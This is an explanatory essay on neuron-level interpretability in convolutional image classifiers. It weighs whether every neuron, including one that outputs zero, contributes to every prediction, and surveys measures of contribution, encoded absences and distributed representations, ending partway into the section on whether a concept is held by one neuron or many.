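# Polysemantic and entangled neurons in convolutional networks: does every neuron contribute to every prediction?

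## Neurons, activations and distributed representation in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network sorts images into categories by passing each image through layers of simple computing units, called neurons, and producing a score for every category. It learns its rules from labelled photographs, through training that adjusts a very large number of weights until the scores are right most of the time. The trained network works but is hard to explain. One common way to explain it is to say what each neuron detects, such as a dog's snout or stripes. The argument against this practice is that all neurons take part in every prediction and concepts are entangled across them, so single neurons are the wrong thing to look at. Judging this argument requires some understanding of what a neuron computes and what a "distributed" representation is.

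### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel of a colour photograph. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. In InceptionV1, the classifier used in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), these filters measure seven by seven pixels and move across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image matches the pattern in the weights, as *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes for AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 classes.

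Sliding one filter over the whole image yields a map of sums, and such a map is a channel. Sixty-four filters yield 64 channels, and the next layer takes the whole stack as its input. *Thanks for Nothing* (2019), a paper on predicting where a layer will output zeros, gives a formula for the output of filter z at position (x, y), which in slightly different symbols reads

$$s_z(x,y)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\,\sum_{p=0}^{k-1}\,\sum_{q=0}^{k-1} w_{z,c}(p,q)\;a_c(x+p,\,y+q)$$

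Here C is the number of incoming channels, a_c is the map of channel c, k is the width of the filter, and w contains filter z's weights for each channel. The formula leaves out the bias, a constant that each filter adds to its sum. The sum covers only a k by k window of positions but includes every incoming channel, so a filter has weights for every channel of the layer below.

Each sum then goes through the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy layer with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Another has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum before the ReLU, called the pre-activation, is −3.018, so the neuron outputs zero. A pre-activation of −0.001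 would also have given zero, so the next layer receives no information about how far below zero the pre-activation was. Such zeros are common. For one AlexNet unit that looked like a butterfly detector, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports 596,734 activations of exactly zero on photographs from ImageNet, the standard training collection, including some photographs of butterflies.

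Between some of the layers, pooling shrinks the maps: from each small window the network keeps only the largest value, or the average. Then more filters follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how Zeiler and Fergus visualised AlexNet's filters in 2014 and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. At the end a short list of numbers remains. In ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, the list has 2,048 entries, as *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) notes, one for each channel of the last stack after averaging over positions. A final weighted sum turns the list into scores:

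score of a class = bias + (weight 1 × activation 1) + … + (weight 2,048 × activation 2,048)

Each class has its own weights, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. AlexNet puts fully connected layers before this last step. A neuron in a fully connected layer has a weight for every number in the layer below and outputs one number.

### Why a channel counts as a neuron

A convolutional filter outputs a map rather than a single number, and researchers differ on what to call a neuron. Feucht and Bau use the word for the filter together with its map, and mention that some researchers reserve it for a single (x, y) position within the map. *Tinkering Under the Hood* (2016) follows the narrower usage and treats individual activations as neurons. The argument for treating the whole channel as a neuron is that one set of weights produces the entire map. Each position covers a different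 part of the image but responds to the same pattern, so a description such as "dog snout" applies to the whole channel. In what follows, a neuron is one channel, or one unit of a fully connected layer, and its activation is the map or number it outputs for a given image.

In a layer with N neurons, an image produces N numbers at each position. Averaging each neuron's map over all positions, as *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) does, also gives N numbers. Either set of numbers defines a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. Dey and colleagues collected a million such points from InceptionV1, one from a random position in each of a million images.

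A list of N weights, one per neuron, describes a direction in this space. The reading along that direction is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two neurons with activations 2 and 1 give a reading of 1.5. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, because a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the rest gives back its activation. A class score is also a reading along a direction, plus a constant. The dispute over single neurons can therefore be stated in terms of directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* allows that the axes, which correspond to single neurons, might not be interpretable while other directions in the same space are.

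### Local, sparse and distributed codes

The vocabulary for these possibilities comes from the 1980s. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a local representation as one that gives each entity its own computing element. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities. The paper grants that local representations are easier to understand, but warns that this understanding can be "illusory" if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interactions. Barez and colleagues credit *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) with showing that networks can learn distributed representations and that the neurons in them encoded interpretable features. So the early literature did not treat distributed representations and individually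 interpretable neurons as opposites.

Neuroscientists call the extreme local case a grandmother cell, meaning one brain cell that is active when, and only when, a person recognises her grandmother. Jerry Lettvin, a cognitive scientist, coined the term around 1969 as part of a joke in a course at MIT. The idea regained some respectability in 2005, when recordings from epilepsy patients showed a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the same cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The researchers who made the recordings interpreted them as evidence for a sparse code, in which each object activates a small group of cells and any one cell is silent most of the time. In machine learning, Barez and colleagues trace sparse methods back to work by Olshausen and Field in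 1996.

The table shows four objects in each kind of code. The digits stand for neurons N1 to N4 in order, and a 1 means the neuron is active.

| Object | Local code | Sparse code | Dense distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| cat | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 |
| bus | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 0 |

This four-neuron example understates how sparse such codes are, since a sparse code in a layer of thousands would activate far less than half of the neurons. The sparse code here is still distributed, because each object activates two neurons and each neuron responds to two objects. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) accordingly calls such representations "sparsely distributed".

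A direction reads out each object exactly in the dense code, even though this code looks the most tangled of the three, with every neuron active for three of the four objects. For example, the sum of the four activations divided by three, minus N1, is 1 for the dog and 0 for the other objects. This readout stays correct if activations add when two objects appear together. The sparse code fails under the same assumption, because a dog and a car together give 1 1 1 1, as do a cat and a bus, and nothing downstream can tell the two scenes apart. The number of neurons that concepts share is therefore a poor guide to whether one can separate them.

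Hinton and colleagues preferred codes in which features share units because such codes can be more accurate. They considered units that switch on whenever a feature, such as an edge with a certain position and orientation, falls within a zone of radius r. With n units and k parameters to determine, the accuracy of the code is proportional to n × r^(k−1). Widening the zones therefore makes the code as a whole more precise, even though each unit becomes less specific. For a feature with six parameters, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. This method, which they call coarse coding, works only when the features present at one time are far enough apart. If they are too close together, each zone contains several features at once, which is the problem in the dog and car example above.

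### Three things that "distributed" can mean

Writers use "distributed" for at least three separate properties of a network: many neurons represent one concept (*spread*), one neuron helps represent many concepts (*sharing*), and every neuron contributes to every output (*participation*).

The 1986 definition requires both spread and sharing. So does a later formulation of Hinton's, reported in *Representation Learning for Weakly Supervised Relation Extraction* (2021), which describes a "many-to-many relationship" between concepts and neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses "distributed representation" only for spread and calls sharing "superposition". Other authors use "superposition" more narrowly, for a layer that represents more concepts than it has neurons. The newsletter item *What one neuron knows* describes a distributed representation as one in which "the totality of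 many neurons' activations" represents the presence or absence of an object, which is close to participation. Hinton and colleagues took a more limited view, expecting different modules for different kinds of thing, with distributed codes inside each module. They summed this up as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

None of these properties brings the others with it, and small examples are enough to show it.

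- Spread without sharing: a dog activates N1 and N2, a car activates N3 and N4. Each concept uses two neurons, and no neuron serves both.
- Sharing without spread: N1 outputs 1 for a dog and 2 for a car, and no other neuron responds to either. One neuron serves two concepts, and neither concept uses a second neuron.
- Spread and sharing without participation: take the sparse code from the table and let the dog score be N1 + N2, the cat score N2 + N3, the car score N3 + N4 and the bus score N4 + N1. Each object gets the highest score for its own class, and half the neurons have no weight in any given score.
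- Participation without spread or sharing: take the local code, but let every neuron idle at 0.1 when its object is absent, and let the dog score be N1 − N2 − N3 − N4. Every neuron now adds or subtracts something in every image, although each still stands for one object only.

Even with a formula, it is easy to confuse the spread of one concept over several neurons with the sharing of one neuron by several concepts. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an ideal layer in which all information about lamps goes through a lamp neuron and all information about beds through a bed neuron. It requires that the signal of a concept in one neuron equal its signal in the whole layer. For a single concept, this excludes only spread, since the lamp neuron could still respond to something else. It also excludes sharing once every concept in the layer has a neuron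 to itself.

### The argument against reading single neurons

With these distinctions in place the argument runs as follows.

1. Every neuron contributes to every prediction, even a neuron that outputs zero.
2. Concepts inevitably become entangled across neurons.
3. Therefore nobody can reliably read off the meaning of a single neuron.

Whether every neuron contributes to every prediction depends on how one measures contribution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual formula for one unit's influence on another as the sending unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. By that measure, a neuron with zero activation has no influence, whatever its weight, so the claim is false whenever a ReLU outputs zero. Defending the claim requires a measure that gives an inactive neuron some credit, for instance by comparing its zero activation with its activations on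 other images. Even with such a measure, the claim may not hold for every neuron. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) found channels in ResNet-34 that output only zeros for a whole set of validation images, so no image in that set provides a nonzero activation for comparison. A defender of the claim must also specify how small a contribution can be and still count.

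*Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses example images to find a direction for a concept such as "striped", and treats the concept as entangled with another if the same direction also responds to the other. Measuring the network's sensitivity to stripes then also measures its sensitivity to the other concept. Entanglement therefore involves more than sharing neurons. Even if it happens often, it may not be inevitable. Rudin and colleagues say only that disentanglement is "not guaranteed" in standard networks, which leaves open that some networks achieve it. Hinton and colleagues use the word "inevitably" for a narrower claim, that under coarse coding nearby features activate similar sets of units and so tend to have similar effects. In the same chapter, they note that patterns at right angles to each other do not interfere at all.

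A proof that overlap between concepts is inevitable therefore has to show that their directions cannot all be perpendicular, most obviously by counting. A space with N axes has room for only N mutually perpendicular directions, so, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* states, a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot keep them all perpendicular. That inference is sound, but the proof also needs to show that a layer does carry more independent concepts than it has neurons, and that the resulting overlap matters in practice. When concepts outnumber neurons and activations add, two different mixtures of concepts must produce the same activations, but those mixtures may never occur in a photograph.

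Even if every neuron contributes to every prediction, single neurons may still be readable. In the idling local code, every neuron contributes to every score, yet each has one plain meaning. Entanglement is better evidence against reading neurons if it affects the neurons people label, and affects them badly enough. That conclusion also needs a standard of reliability, because a label that is wrong for one image in a thousand is reliable for some purposes and useless for others. Published statements tend to be more guarded. Dey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that studying what single neurons prefer is "not sufficient, and sometimes misleading". In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) advise against using neurons as the basis for explaining "networks like AlexNet" and recommend other directions.

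That advice assumes that other directions are easier to interpret than single neurons, which experiments can test. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) sets out two rival hypotheses. If interpretability is a property of the activation space as a whole, a random direction should be about as meaningful as a neuron, and single neurons deserve no special attention. If training instead aligns concepts with individual neurons, those neurons are the natural place to look, even in a layer where some concepts overlap. The advice could also be right for reasons unrelated to contribution or entanglement. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear explanations for individual neurons*, object that most labelling methods explain only a neuron's highest activations, and such a label could mislead even in a perfectly local code.

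## What a neuron that outputs zero does to a prediction

Whether a neuron that outputs zero contributed to a prediction depends on what its zero is compared with. Suppose a network scores photographs for the class "Irish setter" with the formula score = 2a − 3b, where neuron a detects features of setters and neuron b detects the snout of a spaniel, a similar breed. A photograph of a setter gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the score is 2 and b adds nothing to the sum. If the photograph had also shown a spaniel's snout, b would have been 1 and the score −1. Compared with that case, b's zero raised the score by 3.

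### Measures of contribution

By the loosest measure, a neuron contributes to a prediction if a chain of nonzero weights connects it to the score. Neuron b qualifies through its weight of −3. So does almost every neuron in a standard network, because a convolutional filter has weights for every channel in the layer below. By this measure, the claim that every neuron contributes to every prediction is true but uninformative, because the answer is the same for every image.

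The weighted term, a neuron's weight multiplied by its activation, depends on the image. It is 2 for image a and 0 for image b. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) proposes a convolution that skips every multiplication by a zero activation. This leaves the scores unchanged because the skipped products would all have been zero.

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly. For b it is −3, even when b outputs zero. But if b's pre-activation is −0.4, a slight change leaves it below zero and b still outputs zero, so the gradient with respect to the pre-activation is 0. Any method that follows gradients from the score back to the pixels has to pass through this ReLU, so b adds nothing to its result.

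Another approach compares each activation with a reference value, such as the neuron's average over many images. If b averages 0.2, its zero on the setter photograph contributes −3 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.6 to the score. If a averages 0.3, it contributes 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4. The two contributions add up to 2, the difference between this photograph's score of 2 and the average score of 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 0. The weighted terms also add up to 2, but all of that comes from a.

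Finally, ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value and recomputes the score. Replacing b with zero changes nothing because b was already zero, but replacing it with its average of 0.2 lowers the score to 1.4.

| Measure | Neuron a (output 1) | Neuron b (output 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the score | yes | yes |
| Weighted term | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient with respect to the activation | 2 | −3 |
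| Gradient with respect to the pre-activation | 2 | 0 |
| Difference from the average | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Drop in score after ablation to zero | 2 | 0 |
| Drop in score after ablation to the mean | 1.4 | 0.6 |

In this one-layer example, the effect of ablating a neuron to zero equals its weighted term, and the effect of ablating it to its mean equals the difference from the average. In deeper layers these equalities may not hold, because a changed activation may switch other neurons on or off.

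In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) argue for comparing a neuron's output with a reference, because a ReLU "that does not fire can still carry information". Their toy network has two inputs and a hidden ReLU. When both inputs have their reference value of 0, the ReLU outputs 2 and the network outputs 0.5. When both inputs are −1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network outputs 0.1. The gradient with respect to either input is then zero, so it doesn't explain the low output. Their method, DeepLIFT, attributes a third of the 0.4 fall to one input and two thirds to the other. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the score backwards through the network in shares, assigns no share to an inactive neuron. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) confirms that this is still true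 of a later version of the method.

The weakness of such comparisons is that the result depends on which reference somebody chooses. The zero of b receives a credit of 0.6 when compared with b's average, 3 when compared with a photograph of a spaniel, for which b = 1, and 0 when compared with a black image for which b is also zero. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, suggest the black image as a baseline for their own measure, conductance, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual image. For a neuron that enters the score linearly, conductance equals the weight multiplied by the change in activation between baseline and image, so b's zero could easily receive no credit. The revised DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), lists how to compute a good reference from data as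 an open question.

Ablation involves the same choice. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) ablates a neuron by fixing it at its activation for a reference input. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues for using the mean activation rather than zero, because zero can be very unusual for some parts of a network and may therefore act as a strong signal, whereas the mean is the natural estimate of an unknown value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, also calls zero an arbitrary value. It lists alternatives, including the neuron's activation on a different input (resample ablation) and the constant that harms the model's performance least (optimal ablation).

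This objection to zero is weaker for a ReLU neuron that is off for most images, because zero is then its most common value and it may rarely output its mean. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes replacing an activation with its most frequent value, which for such a neuron would be zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero was significantly less damaging than the mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that the better choice depended on the layer and the training method. But the least damaging replacement is not always the most informative. Ablation to zero measures what a neuron's activity adds, and it cannot detect what the neuron's inactivity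 contributes, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing.

The measures also disagree in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the scores each measure gave its ten highest-ranked neurons with the effect of switching those neurons off. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for activation alone. They caution that removing neurons one at a time favours gradient times activation, but the size of a neuron's activation still barely predicted its effect on the prediction score.

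### How much information a zero carries

Information theory can be used to compare a zero with an activation without considering any weights. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If a neuron is active for 5% of images, an activation carries −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits, about 58 times as much as a zero, which carries −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.074 bits.

Zeros are far more common, though, which partly makes up for the difference. Averaged over all images, the neuron provides about 0.29 bits per image, and a quarter of that (0.07 bits) comes from zeros. In a layer of 1,000 such neurons that switch on independently, a typical image produces 950 zeros, which together provide 70 bits, and 50 activations, which provide 216 bits. Looking only at the active neurons would therefore miss a substantial part of what the layer encodes, although each zero contributes little.

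Contribution relative to the average follows a similar pattern. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 on the 5% of images that activate it, so its average is 0.05. With a weight of −3, each zero adds 0.15 to the score and each activation subtracts 2.85, which is 19 times as much. Zeros are also 19 times as common, so the effects cancel over the whole set of images. The same holds for any neuron whose activation enters a score linearly, because deviations from an average sum to zero.

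In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) measured how often neurons output zero in VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers. For each neuron, they computed the percentage of zeros over all positions of its map and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The average was 47% in the first convolutional layer and 93% in the last. In the whole network, 631 neurons output zero more than 90% of the time. These percentages count positions rather than images, so a neuron that responds to one small spot in every photograph would have a very high percentage even though its map is never entirely zero.

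Hu and colleagues conclude that a neuron with mostly zero outputs contributes very little to the final result. By the weighted-term measure, this is correct for images on which the neuron outputs zero, but its rare activations can still matter. When they deleted 24 neurons from the last convolutional layer and 619 from the first fully connected layer, the share of images classified correctly fell from 68.4% to 64.1%, although retraining then raised it above its original level. Deleting a neuron changes nothing for images on which it already outputs zero, so the drop must have come from images on which some of these neurons were active.

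How much information a zero carries also depends on what the rest of the network has already established. Suppose that other neurons have narrowed the choice to setter or spaniel, and that b is active for half of the remaining images. A zero from b now carries one bit, enough to decide between two equally likely breeds if b is reliable. But *Logical Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a ReLU can express degrees of a feature's presence, and can express its absence only as zero.

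### Zeros select a linear function

An inactive neuron also takes part in a prediction in another sense, by helping determine which formula gives the score. If u and v are the pre-activations of a and b, then a = ReLU(u) and b = ReLU(v), and the setter score follows one of four formulas, depending on which of the two neurons are active.

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2u − 3v |
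| active | zero | 2u |
| zero | active | −3v |
| zero | zero | 0 |

For the photograph of the setter, u = 1 and v = −0.4, so the second formula applies and the score is 2. The first formula would have given 3.2, because the negative v would have added 1.2 points for a picture that looks very unlike a spaniel. The ReLU removes those points by replacing v with zero.

The same holds for a network of any depth. For a given image, each ReLU either multiplies its pre-activation by 1 or multiplies it by 0. If z is the list of pre-activations in one layer, those in the next layer are

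$$z_{\text{next}} = W D z + b$$

where W contains the weights, b the biases, and D is a diagonal grid with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Substituting one layer into the next leaves a single linear formula for the scores, Ŵx + b̂, in which x is the image and both Ŵ and b̂ depend only on the pattern of active neurons. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, prove that a network of this kind is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers. Each classifier applies within one polytope, a region of the space of images with flat boundaries, and all images in that region produce the same pattern of zeros.

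In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) examine convolutional networks and language models in these terms. They write the pattern as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each switch. A convolutional neuron with a seven-by-seven map has 49 switches, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of switches. In one demonstration, they multiplied all the activations in a layer of InceptionV1 for a photograph of a cougar by the same factor. This left the direction in activation space unchanged, and in a purely linear network it would have left the predicted class unchanged too. InceptionV1 predicted a cheetah instead, because the larger activations pushed some later neurons across their thresholds and a different linear formula applied.

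This analysis supports the claim that inactive neurons matter, because computing Ŵ requires knowing which neurons are zero. But a zero adds no second contribution to those already measured, because a neuron's part in selecting the formula and the loss of its weighted term are two descriptions of the same effect. Neighbouring formulas agree where their regions meet. When v = 0, both formulas, 2u − 3v and 2u, give the same score, so the score does not jump when b switches on and starts to fall only as v rises above zero.

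### Neurons that respond to absence

The setter score is higher because there is no spaniel's snout in the picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence and present evidence that it is common in image classifiers. By their definition, a neuron z encodes the absence of a concept in the context of an image x if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation:

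$$z(x \text{ with the concept}) < z(x \text{ without the concept})$$

In the example, neuron b encodes the presence of the snout. The setter score encodes the snout's absence, which affects the score through b's output of zero.

Hesse and colleagues prove by construction that networks can contain such neurons. A neuron needs only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and a source of positive input, so that it has an activation for the concept to reduce. The positive input can come from the bias, from an average over the previous layer, or from another concept, as it does here from the setter features. In this last case, the neuron responds when setter features are present and the spaniel snout is absent.

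Their first test is a hand-built network modelled on motion-detecting cells in the fruit fly. These cells respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion, which helps the fly distinguish a passing object from an approaching predator, whose shape spreads in several directions. The network takes two video frames and computes one signal for each direction. Its first output is the rightward signal minus the leftward one, and its second is their average. Hesse and colleagues applied two standard explanation methods to the first output. Integrated Gradients, which assigns each pixel a share of the output, highlighted only the rightward motion, and the image patch with the highest activation also showed only rightward motion. Neither method revealed that leftward motion suppresses the output, although that suppression is half of the formula.

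In the next test, training produced the same arrangement without anyone building it in. A small network learned to separate images with one green pixel from images with none. All images also contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, and the number did not depend on the class. In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a neuron that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responded to green. The network did not learn the task reliably, so the published result is the best of five training runs.

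In networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues found the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the last layer before the classifier. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the neuron least. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with a random patch and to 0.03 with a least-activating one. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 neurons in VGG19 and for 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. Earlier layers of ResNet-50 also showed the effect, though it was weak in the middle of the network.

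The researchers selected the patches for their low activations, so a fall was expected, though its size and its persistence in new images were not. Some of the averages fell below zero with larger patches, so the researchers must have measured activations before the ReLU. A strongly negative value in one corner lowers such an average, but the ReLU would set that value to zero before the next layer received it. The fall in activation therefore overstates the change that reaches the class scores.

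Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on predictions more directly. For each validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they identified the most important neuron in the last layer before the classifier and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the image's border. The predicted class changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% when they pasted random patches. But a patch that shows part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they prevented any neuron's activation from rising above its original value, leaving only suppression, the predicted class changed for 8.2% of images with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones. Most of the original effect therefore depended on added evidence. The remaining difference of 4.7 percentage points is a conservative estimate of the effect of suppression, because the patches targeted only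 one neuron per image.

In several examples, a neuron was important for one class, and the patches that activated it least came from a similar class. One neuron combined features of the Border Collie with the absence of features of the Leonberger, another long-haired dog. This fits the setter example, where a missing feature helps to separate two breeds that share most of their visible features. The evidence is qualitative, and the researchers chose three of eight patches by hand for each published example. The full sets showed that some neurons encode the absence of several different concepts.

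### Why standard explanations miss absences

An attribution method divides a score among the pixels of the image it is given, so it cannot highlight a spaniel's snout in the setter photograph, which does not contain one. Feature visualisation searches for an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, so if a snout suppresses the neuron, the image it finds will leave the snout out. Explanations built on a neuron's top-activating images miss the snout for the same reason. Even methods that use the full range of activations usually start from values after the ReLU, where images that suppress the neuron and images that are irrelevant to it both give zero.

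Hesse and colleagues propose a small change to each technique. The first is to compute the attribution for "setter" on photographs of other breeds, where the spaniel's snout is visible and receives a negative attribution. They call this non-target attribution. The second is to search for the image that minimizes a neuron's pre-activation. In the motion detector, both changes revealed the leftward motion that the standard methods had missed. However, negative attributions are noisy and do not by themselves prove that a concept suppresses the neuron. Non-target attribution also requires a lot of computation when there are many classes, because each class needs attributions on images from the others.

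Overlooking the effect of an absent feature can have practical consequences. In a public collection of skin lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear next to coloured patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this flaw by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They trained one network without correction, one with a penalty for using the patch as evidence for "benign", and one with an additional penalty for using its absence as evidence for "malignant". The table gives the average accuracy over both classes.

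| Training | Test images without patches | Test images with patches on malignant lesions only |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for presence | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalties for presence and absence | 0.81 | 0.59 |

On images without patches, the network with both penalties reached 0.81, the same as a network trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that they had removed the bias. In the reversed test, however, the network classified only 43% of the malignant lesions with a coloured patch correctly, which suggests that some of the bias remained. The network with only the penalty for presence classified 17% of them correctly. The network without correction classified none correctly, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer.

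### Neurons that contribute nothing

So a neuron that outputs zero can raise a score, and networks use this. The claim that every neuron contributes to every prediction is still too broad, because some neurons are connected to the output but make no difference by any other measure.

One exception is a neuron that outputs zero for every image. Its mean output is also zero, so ablating it to the mean or to zero changes nothing. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) call a neuron "stably inactive" if its pre-activation never exceeds zero for any valid input. Deleting such a neuron doesn't change the network's output for any valid input. Testing a sample of images can't prove that a neuron is stably inactive, because an untested input might activate it. Their algorithm therefore solves one optimisation problem for the whole network,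 searching for valid inputs that switch neurons into a state, on or off, not yet observed. Once the solver has proved that no such inputs remain, every neuron that has never been active is stably inactive. In classifiers of handwritten digits trained with a penalty on large weights, they could remove about 20% of the neurons without changing the network's function, by deleting those that were always off and merging some that were always on. These networks were small and fully connected, so the percentage may not hold for classifiers of photographs.

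*Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* found 13 neurons, or channels, that always output zero in one early layer of ResNet-34, a classifier of photographs. Replacing the zeros with random positive noise in all 13 neurons raised the network's loss, a measure of its errors, by 1.27. Doing so in one neuron at a time raised it by 0.02. A similar network without skip connections, which carry the output of one layer past the next, had two such neurons, and adding noise to them had practically no effect. One possible explanation is that later layers of ResNet-34 use the same channels for other features, so the skip connections carry the noise into those features. The experiment shows that these neurons could influence a prediction if they were active, but not that they influence any prediction on real photographs, since none of the validation images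 activated them.

A neuron with a constant output above zero is a less obvious exception. If it always outputs 0.5 and has a weight of 4, it adds 2 to the score for every image, and ablating it to zero would lower the score by 2. But the network would behave identically if one deleted the neuron and added 2 to the bias. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* notes that fixing any neuron at a constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) points out that in convolutional layers, a constant map does not have a constant effect near the edge of the image, because filters there overlap a border of added zeros. Away from the edge, the neuron adds the same amount for every image, so it cannot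 help the network tell them apart.

The remaining exception applies to one image at a time. Suppose that neuron m feeds only into neuron h, whose pre-activation is 2m − 5, and that m never exceeds 1. Then h always outputs zero, and m has no effect on the scores. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* uses cases of this kind to show that even a strongly active neuron may contribute nothing. The exception holds only if every neuron that m feeds into would stay off for any value that m might take. Suppose instead that the pre-activation of h is p − 4m, with p = 1 and m = 1. It equals −3, so h outputs zero, and both the gradient and relevance propagation assign zero to m. Yet m is the only reason h is off, since ablating m to zero would raise h to 1. The exception must be rare for a whole channel, because a channel feeds into every filter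 of the next layer and skip connections give its signal further routes.

A neuron can also affect the scores without affecting the prediction. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. If b had a weight of −3 for every class, its activation would shift all the scores equally without changing the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average weight across classes before calculating contributions.

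Given these exceptions, the claim holds only conditionally. *A neuron that outputs zero contributes to a class score, relative to its average activation over a stated set of images, if replacing the zero with that average would change the score.* In the layer just before the scores, this includes every neuron that is active on at least some of the images and has a nonzero weight for the class. In earlier layers, whether a neuron contributes also depends on which later neurons are active for the image being classified. The contribution can be very small. Dhamdhere and colleagues changed the predicted class of an image by switching off, on average, fewer than four of 5,484 neurons.

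## Whether a concept is held by one neuron or spread over many

A neuron can raise or lower a class score without representing anything a person could name, so measuring its contribution doesn't establish what it represents. Labelling one neuron "dog" explains little if the evidence for dogs is spread over fifty neurons. To find out how widely concepts are spread, researchers have measured how well concepts match single neurons, random directions in activation space, and directions fitted to labelled images.

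### Random directions can look as meaningful as neurons

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the images that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether this works better for neurons than for other directions. Let φ(x) be the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer, and let I be a set of images that the network did not see in training. For neuron i, they looked for images that come close to

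$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I}\ \langle \varphi(x),\, e_i \rangle$$

Here e_i is the axis of neuron i, and the angle brackets denote the reading along it. They then replaced e_i with a random direction v:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I}\ \langle \varphi(x),\, v \rangle$$

They did this for AlexNet and for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In both networks, the top images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as the top images for a neuron. In the MNIST network, for example, one neuron's images shared a round lower stroke, and one random direction's images shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that in the higher layers, "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the semantic information.

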